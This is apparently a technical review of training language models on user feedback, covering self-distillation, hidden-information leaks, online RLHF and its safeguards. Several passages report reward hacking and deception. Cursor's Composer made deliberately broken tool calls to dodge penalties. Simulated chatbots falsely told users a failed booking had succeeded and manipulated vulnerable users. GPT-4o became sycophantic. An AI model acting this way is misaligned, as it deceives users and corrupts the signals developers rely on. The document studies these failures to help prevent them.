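*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, by Jin, Xu and colleagues, tests rewriting on WildChat. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of all WildChat user messages, or 36% of follow-ups, as another attempt at the same request with some feedback. For each of these, Llama 3.1 8B used the user's message to revise the unsatisfactory answer. The researchers then trained Llama with DPO to prefer the revision to the original. As a baseline, they had Llama write new answers without seeing the complaint or the old answer.

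| Preferred answers in training | Held-out WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Written from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewritten using the complaint | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

The first column of scores shows how often OpenAI's o3 model, playing the user, preferred the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one. The other two columns show results on standard tests of instruction following. Most of the improvement came without any complaint. Complaints added 5.7 points on conversations like those in the training data, but about one point or less on the standard tests.

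The results also depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that looked low in quality for other reasons. Training raised scores by 23.4 points on the user test and 17.7 on the standard ones with these filters, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 without them.

Some of the noise may come from how the researchers built the data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama reconstruct the answers. A user who complained that ChatGPT left out the statistics may therefore appear to be complaining about a Llama answer that includes them. The same mismatch occurs when a forum post is edited but keeps its earlier votes.

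Their method could also leak the user's reaction into the training prompt. Each prompt has a short summary of the user's preferences, which a model writes from the user's message history. If that history contains the complaint, the summary might include "likes statistics" before the user has asked for any. In the evaluation, the researchers avoided this by summarizing only earlier conversations, and the same rule would work for training.

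### A teacher that has read the complaint

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites. They use one model in two roles, as a student that reads only the conversation and as a teacher that also reads the user's next message. The method, called self-distillation, works like this:

1. The student reads the conversation so far, $x$, and writes an answer, $y$.
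2. The user replies with a message, $o$.
3. The teacher receives $x$ and $o$, with a note that $o$ is a future message it should use as a guide. It doesn't write an answer. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or piece of a word) of the student's answer.
4. For each token $y_i$, the training program compares the teacher's probability, $T_i(y_i)$, with the student's, $S_i(y_i)$:

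$$A_i = \ln \frac{T_i(y_i)}{S_i(y_i)}$$

5. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Here $S_i$ and $T_i$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible token at position $i$, based on the answer up to that point. On average, these updates are the same as those from minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}(S_i \,\|\, T_i)$$

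Training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, so that the student moves toward the teacher and not the other way round.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet" and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, using invented figures, that after "YES" the student gives a comma a probability of 60% and stopping a probability of 30%, while the teacher gives them 5% and 90%. Then $A_i$ is $\ln(0.05/0.6) = -2.5$ for the comma and $\ln(0.9/0.3) = +1.1$ for stopping. "YES" was fine, so its probability should hardly change. A bad mark for the whole answer would have penalized "YES" too.

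Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that the teacher updates on the user's reply by Bayes' rule. Literal Bayesian updating on a reply like "that's wrong" would often make a wrong answer more probable, because users write those words more often after wrong answers. The method works only if the teacher treats the reply as advice instead, which depends on how well the model follows its prompt.

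The training data was 14,000 conversations, with about 50,000 follow-ups, from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests instructions that software can check. Randomly chosen WildChat conversations gave smaller gains on both tests and a slight loss on hard math and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts.

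GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the logged answers, so the researchers checked whether Qwen3-4B had improved by copying these answers. Training it to imitate them directly lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying can't explain the gains. The study does not compare the method with one that used the same follow-ups only as labels.

Hübotter and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, a standard method that learns only from whether each attempt passed, on programming problems where the feedback consists of error messages and failed tests. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% after self-distillation and 41.2% after GRPO. Self-distillation still did better when they averaged the teacher's ratings into one number per answer, so some of the advantage came from the content of the feedback. A very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did better with GRPO, presumably because it was a poor judge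 of its own mistakes. The teacher also had to change more slowly than the student. When it always used the student's latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

### Apologies for errors not yet made

The student's input stops at the observation cutoff, but the student learns to match a teacher whose input also includes the user's reaction. After reading "that's wrong", the teacher may be more likely to begin with "Sorry". A student that learns this will apologize to people who have just asked their first question.

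How far the habit spreads depends partly on the order of the student and the teacher in the KL term. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of answers draw a complaint and the student can't tell from the question which ones will. The teacher opens with an apology half the time after a complaint and once in a thousand answers otherwise. With the loss above, the best student averages the teacher's log-odds and apologizes in 0.4% of answers. If the developer swaps the student and the teacher, the best student averages the teacher's probabilities instead and apologizes in 10% of answers.

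*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports a related habit. The researchers gave the teacher example answers or passages of text, and the students sometimes began with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. The paper also found that the swapped version worked best in practice.

In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher worked solutions to visual reasoning problems. The trained student cited a "reference solution" that it had never been given, and in one case began to treat its own calculation as possibly wrong because this solution supposedly differed. These references became more frequent throughout 100 training steps. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

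Yang and colleagues explain the decline by splitting the loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

Here $X$ is the question, $R$ the hidden text, $Y_{<t}$ the answer so far and $Y_t$ the next token. $\mathcal{L}^*$ measures the student's distance from the teacher's average prediction over all the hidden texts that could accompany the question. The second term is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the hidden text. The student can't reduce this term because it never sees $R$. Yang and colleagues argue that once the student is close to the average, the remaining updates mostly reflect individual hidden texts, and the student starts to memorize which text goes with which question.

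This account doesn't cover the simplest leak. If the teacher opens every answer with "Based on the text", the phrase reveals nothing about which text the teacher read, so the mutual information for those words is zero. But the average teacher still uses the phrase every time, and so would a student that reached the ideal loss. The 10% apology rate is also an average of this kind. A developer who removed the second term entirely would still have to deal with such phrases.

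Studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *CEPO* (2026) reports that two self-distillation methods made a model worse on four of five benchmarks than it was before training. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counted leaks in tests on TauBench, which simulates customer service, and found no increase during training.

The type of hidden information may explain part of the difference. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), borrows a rule from robotics that resembles the earlier test for user edits. Under this rule, hidden information is safe if the student could infer it from what it will perceive in use, and harmful if the student would have to presuppose or memorize it. The complaint about YES or NO is safe because the instruction was in the request. A complaint that a plot should have been blue is not, unless the user had mentioned a color. *Hypotheses-Guided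 Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) makes more complaints safe by giving the teacher and the student the same notes on the user's preferences, while only the teacher also reads the next message.

### Filters against leaks

The easiest way to filter is to add an instruction to the prompt. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues instruct the model in the rewriting prompt not to mention the user's feedback. The teacher's prompt in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) includes "Do not quote or describe the context."

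Such instructions can work well against explicit references. *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a paper on training models to propose research ideas, compares six ways of keeping hidden material out of the generated text. With five of them, only 0 to 2% of outputs actually referred to it. But this count includes only outputs that quote or refer to the hidden material, so it would miss a rewrite that silently makes the plot blue.

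Other filters change the training. Shenfeld and colleagues ignored the loss on the first few tokens of each answer, which largely stopped the unwanted openings without reducing accuracy. They call this a heuristic fix, and it wouldn't prevent a reference to an unseen solution halfway through an answer. *MASS* (2026) hides different random parts of the reference solution from the teacher and compares the resulting predictions.

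*DemoPSD* (2026) estimates each token's contribution to leakage by how far the hidden text shifts the teacher's predictions, and weakens the teacher's influence at the tokens that contribute most. But a large shift can also reflect what the student should learn. In the example about water, the teacher's and student's predictions differ most at the comma, which is where the answer went wrong.

In Yang and colleagues' method, an automatic check of the final answer determines whether tokens become more or less likely. The teacher only adjusts the size of each token's change, by at most 20%. This method averaged 56.2% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for ordinary self-distillation. Chat conversations rarely come with such a check, so a developer would have to use a label, such as the bad mark for 16 kilometers, to set the direction of the change.

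### Revisions with and without feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether feedback helps a model repair an answer without any training. They started with 500 difficult requests and o3's answers to them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four broken versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with a different kind of planted error: swapping a cause with its effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. For each error, it also wrote a short user complaint explaining how to fix it.

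The researchers also took 1,000 real complaints from a collection of public chat logs. They used a model to exclude complaints that would not improve the answer for other users, such as one from someone who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. This removed about half of the complaints.

Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revised every answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Both prompts forbade hindsight and any sign that the text was a revision. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and chose the better one or declared a tie.

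| Answers and reviser | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred revision without | Judge preferred revision with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% |

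(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9%, but the gain is similar.)

Feedback raised the fix rate in every row, yet in three of the four the judge more often preferred the revision made without it. That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since both revisions may have fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where just the revision made with feedback had fixed it. For planted errors, the judge chose that revision 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviser and about 81% of the time with Qwen3-8B. For real complaints, it did so 34% of the time with Gemini and 54% with Qwen.

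Complaints helped more when they explained the fix. These raised the fix rate for planted errors by about 9 points for Gemini and 32 for Qwen, compared with about 3 and 10 for a bare "wrong". So roughly two-thirds of the benefit came from information that a good-or-bad label would leave out.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to miss errors it could not have fixed itself. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% when it needed the complaint to fix it. The judge also appears to have rewarded changes of tone and formatting, which were more common in revisions made without feedback.

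Style may be the larger factor, because the judge could detect the planted errors when two answers differed in little else. In such pairs, it chose the original over the copy with errors at least 96.6% of the time.

The results for real complaints are less certain. The checker judged each revision against the same complaint the reviser had read, so a revision that followed a mistaken complaint could count as a fix. The checker also agreed poorly with human annotators on real complaints (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real complaints may therefore have been correct choices.

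These findings weaken the earlier case against user feedback but don't overturn it. Liu and colleagues had called follow-ups a noisy signal, and their models scored lower on WildBench after training on answers written with the complaint in view. GPT-4 scored the answers, so a bias toward polished writing could explain part of the drop. That bias wouldn't explain why users praised chatbots for complying with requests the chatbots should have refused. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also set aside about half of the real complaints, which is a lot of noise for anyone training a general-purpose model.

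A biased judge is also a problem for filtering. Jin and colleagues needed a reward model to remove bad rewrites, and such a filter could also discard corrections whose value only the user could see. Polishing the corrected answers may not prevent this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini revise some answers without feedback, then revise them again either with or without the complaint. In the 123 cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, the judge chose it just 34.2% of the time.

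## Online training on live user reactions

Researchers have trained models on the user complaints in WildChat, but those users were talking to other models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* argues that a deployed model would gain much more by learning continually from its own conversations than by training on a fixed log like this. This is online RLHF, in which a company repeatedly collects reactions to its current model and trains on them, so each new model changes what the next batch of users reacts to.

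### One cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs the cycle about every five hours for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. If the new version does no worse on a set of tests, Cursor releases it.

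Reactions can get into the text, or affect later text, at every step of such a loop:

| Step | What happens | How a reaction can contaminate the data |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The model writes, and nobody has reacted yet | The model may repeat phrases it learned from leaks in earlier rounds |
| Reaction | Users rate, complain, retry or edit | Retries and edits produce new text |
| Reward | The company turns the log into scores | Follow-ups and later edits enter the reward model's input if it runs past the cutoff |
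| Update | The policy shifts toward high scores | A leaked bonus becomes a habit |
| Release | Users meet the new model | The habit becomes part of the conversations they react to |

A company can avoid the leak in the third row by attaching each reaction directly to the answer the model wrote. No reward model then scores the text, so a telltale phrase can't skew the reward. But most answers get no reaction, so companies train reward models to predict the missing reactions.

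### The marker over several rounds

In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.51 points and a KL coefficient of 0.1 multiplied the odds of an edit marker by 164. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, with the KL penalty measured from that policy and the same bonus, the odds multiply by 164 every round. The marker then goes from 0.1% of stories to 14% after one round and 96% after two.

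The bonus should shrink during online training. It arose because authors added markers after the votes came in, and more often to popular stories. The policy writes its markers before anyone has voted, so most of them give no information about the votes.

Suppose people post the policy's stories on the forum and edit them as human authors do, adding a marker to 3.0% of the popular stories that lack one and 1.8% of the unpopular ones. After the first round, 14% of all stories have a marker when posted, so 16.7% of popular stories and 15.7% of unpopular ones in the fresh data end up with one. If a developer pairs popular stories with unpopular ones at random, the marked story is the popular one in 51.9% of the pairs where only one has a marker, down from 62.7%. The bonus falls from about 0.5 points to 0.08.

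What happens next depends on where training starts.

| Round | Same bonus every round | Fresh data, starting from the last policy | Fresh data, starting from the original policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 96% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 35% | 11% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 43% | 0.3% |

If training starts from the last policy, fresh data slow the spread of the marker but don't reverse it, because that policy already writes markers and a bonus near zero doesn't train it to stop. Starting again from the original policy removes the learned tendency. But the marker is then rare in the next batch of stories, so the authors' edits make it informative again and the bonus returns. In this example, the share of stories with the marker keeps swinging between roughly 0.3% and 9%.

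Reusing old data preserves the bonus. If the developer trains the second round's reward model on equal numbers of old and fresh pairs, and continues from the last policy, the marker appears in 40% of stories instead of 26%. With nine old pairs for every fresh one, it appears in 83%.

If readers like the marker itself, the bonus never fades below the level that this preference alone would justify, and fresh data will confirm it. If they find the marker silly at the top of a story nobody has read, fresh data can train the model to stop using it. A dislike that made the marked story win only 45% of otherwise equal pairs would outweigh the remaining leak and reduce the share of stories with the marker from 14% to about 5%. This correction works only while some stories still lack the marker. At 99.98%, the figure for the third round with a constant bonus, only about one random pair in 2,000 would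 include both a marked and an unmarked story.

Reusing a model's outputs as training text can also preserve a habit. OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality behind its models' goblin metaphors in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never offered it. Mentions of goblins still became more common in GPT-5.5. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of them, and OpenAI had started training the model before it found the cause.

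### Old data and old policies

The best experiment on repeated RLHF supports keeping old data, although the marker example seems to favor throwing it away. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a large reward model in place of human judges. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, the large reward model compared the answers, and a small reward model learned from the comparisons.

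Repeating the process brought the small reward model closer to the judge, though the improvement leveled off after about three rounds. Training on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each policy from the original model was the most reliable choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited a reward model's errors.

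The judge in this experiment read exactly the text that the reward model read, so the old comparisons were as good as the new ones. But when old data contain leaked verdicts, every reuse brings the leak back. A developer who can rebuild the old records with a strict cutoff can benefit from more data without reintroducing the leak. If the original text is gone, the developer has to weigh a more accurate reward model against a bonus that lasts longer.

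### Performative prediction

Some predictions change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and work out what happens when someone keeps retraining the model that makes them. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the last one produced:

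$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is an example and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures prediction error. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data distribution can shift per unit change in the parameters, $\gamma$ the least curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ a limit on how fast the loss's slope can change. Retraining converges if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The theorem also requires the loss to be strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining a chatbot will converge.

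In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so no stable model exists and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Similarly, the marker comes and goes when each round restarts from the original policy.

A stable model is not necessarily a good one. If every story has a marker, every pair ties on that feature, so retraining doesn't remove the marker. Even the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively optimal*, may be undesirable. In their example, a biased coin's bias shifts toward the prediction, and the optimal model exaggerates the bias because a more certain outcome is easier to predict. A company that minimized this loss would likewise have a reason to make its users more predictable.

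Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about cases in which the model has a strong influence. In one example, a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the ones with high predictions more prominence, which raises their watch time. Let $f^*$ be the quality of the videos and $f_t$ the predictions in round $t$. If watch time is $\alpha f^* + \beta f_t$, retraining with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions gives

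$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback, not the smoothness of the loss. Each round multiplies any remaining error by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, so a large enough penalty makes the predictions converge to a multiple of $f^*$ even when the feedback is very strong. Suppose quality accounts for 10% of watch time and the model's own ranking for 90%. With no penalty, 35% of the initial error remains after ten rounds and 1% after 44.

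Hardt also calculates how much keeping old data slows the reduction of error in language models trained on a mixture of real text and their own output. If each round uses only new data, half of it real, the error halves every round, and 0.1% of the initial error remains after ten rounds. If the developer instead adds the same mixture to a growing pool that starts at the size of one batch, 34% remains after ten rounds.

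These results are reassuring about leaked markers if fresh records are clean, but not about harmful behavior that users reliably reward. In Hardt's model, $f^*$ is the part of the response that doesn't depend on the current model. If users have a lasting taste for flattery, that taste is part of $f^*$, and retrained models will learn it.

### Love reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to an answer, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions, using a million examples sampled so that 10% had a heart. The input consisted of up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and, last, the answer being judged, so nothing the user wrote afterwards could leak in.

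The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight the hearts had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
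| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

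The hearts were real rewards from users. The chatbot said "bye" before the heart arrived, so the word did not leak the user's reaction, and a new policy can say it too. The reward model's error was in how it assigned credit. When a user says thanks and goodbye after getting good advice, the chatbot says goodbye back and the user puts the heart on that farewell, although some of the credit belongs to the advice.

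In the live test, people gave more hearts to the new versions, but this doesn't show that they liked the farewells. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

They checked whether a reward model can learn from answers labeled good or bad individually instead of in pairs. On Anthropic's data for helpful chatbots, accuracy was only about 3% lower. However, each label in that test came from a comparison of two answers to the same conversation, so no answer got a good label merely because the earlier turns had gone well. The test therefore doesn't cover the problem with the farewells. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, which would allow a farewell when the user is leaving but not in the middle of a conversation.

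### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much of the change in behavior came from the ratings.

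OpenAI's explanation is that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, which means the reward for flattery reflected a real preference. Nothing in the account suggests that users' verdicts leaked into the text. A leak would have produced high reward model scores with no matching gain among real users, but the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead.

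OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement on the same episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That is a sensible response to a reward people give too easily, but it would do little about a leak, since a long-term rating can leak into the text as easily as a thumbs-up.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated several rounds of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In one setting, the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. It learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, because they believed it and gave high ratings that they would have taken back once they learned the truth.

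In simulated therapy conversations, only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from hints in their background and to behave well with everyone else. Adding safety training or using a language model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others. The simulated users were easier to exploit than most people, so the study shows that training on user reactions can produce manipulation, but not how often it does.

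### Gaps in Cursor's reward

Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. Both arose from faults in how Cursor turned the log into rewards, and neither involved a leaked verdict or a reward that users gave.

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make broken calls, which could never earn it a bad mark. Suppose a success is worth +1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt is then worth −0.4 on average, while a broken call is worth nothing either way, so breaking the call pays. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. (Discarding unpopular posts from a forum dataset is a similar mistake, but a forum author doesn't get retrained on the result every five hours.)

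Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same symptom with a different cause in the language model Beam. Part of Beam's training used simulated users who withheld information, so Beam had to ask for it. The model then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations, and the developers added penalties to stop this. Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, asked too few questions.

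Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulated training does, because real users want to get things done, so each trick becomes, in effect, a bug report. This holds for broken tool calls, which annoy people. But they acknowledge that it depends on the reward capturing what users want. Flattery may be harder to catch this way, since GPT-4o's flattery pleased the people who tested it. Cursor reported modest gains in a live comparison, where users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

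Some developers prefer not to train the writing model on live user reactions. *PushGen* (2025), on a system that writes phone notifications for videos, found that people click more when a notification names a pop idol or includes a specific number. Training the model on clicks risked making it invent such details, so the developers put off reinforcement learning and used the reward model only to choose between finished notifications. Clicks still rose by 14% where the system's notifications replaced the existing ones.

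### Safeguards in a live loop

The most useful check for a leaked verdict is to test the reward model on answers that nobody has reacted to, and then see how real users respond. Han and colleagues did this with ten chatbot versions that they had not trained on hearts. The reward model scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when users tried each version.

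A policy trained against the reward model is a harder test of it, because training exploits the reward model's errors. For the two versions trained on hearts, the average predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, while the actual heart rate rose by 9.7% and 28%. The 95% intervals for the actual gains, roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%, include the predictions. If the reward model had depended on leaked reactions, the predicted gains would probably have been much larger than the actual ones.

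The developer has to repeat the check in every round, because good results on last month's answers are weak evidence about a phrase the model has only just started to use. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model learns from an earlier policy's answers, and that even unlimited data of that kind may not lead to the best policy.

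The next safeguard is to test on held-out users, whose reactions never enter the training data, so the policy can't have adapted to them individually. It also helps to test on later data, as Han and colleagues did with 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. Their reward model reached an AUC of 0.85. But new users and later dates don't remove a leak if the same faulty software prepares the test data. The developer should therefore count the held-out users' actual reactions to the new model, as well as checking how well the reward model predicts them.

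Randomized exposure shows whether the model caused a change in those reactions. If hearts become more common in December, the new model may be the cause, or people may just be in a better mood. Keeping a random group of users on an older, fixed model separates the two explanations. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that shift partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that human preferences drift enough for reward models to need regular recalibration.

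The same method can test a single phrase. The company could delete "bye" from a random half of the answers that contain it, before users see them. Since chance decides who sees the word, a difference in hearts shows what users think of it. The test is slow because hearts are rare. At one heart per thousand answers, the company would need about 1.6 million answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference.

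Randomized tests can't detect a harmful habit that users enjoy, as OpenAI found. To detect one, a company has to measure the behavior separately, and it has to be prepared to stop a release based on the result. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems such as deception or personality even when live tests look good. Averages can also hide harm to a few people. If a model misleads the 2% of users who reward it for doing so, the average rating among everyone else stays the same, so the company has to check vulnerable groups separately.
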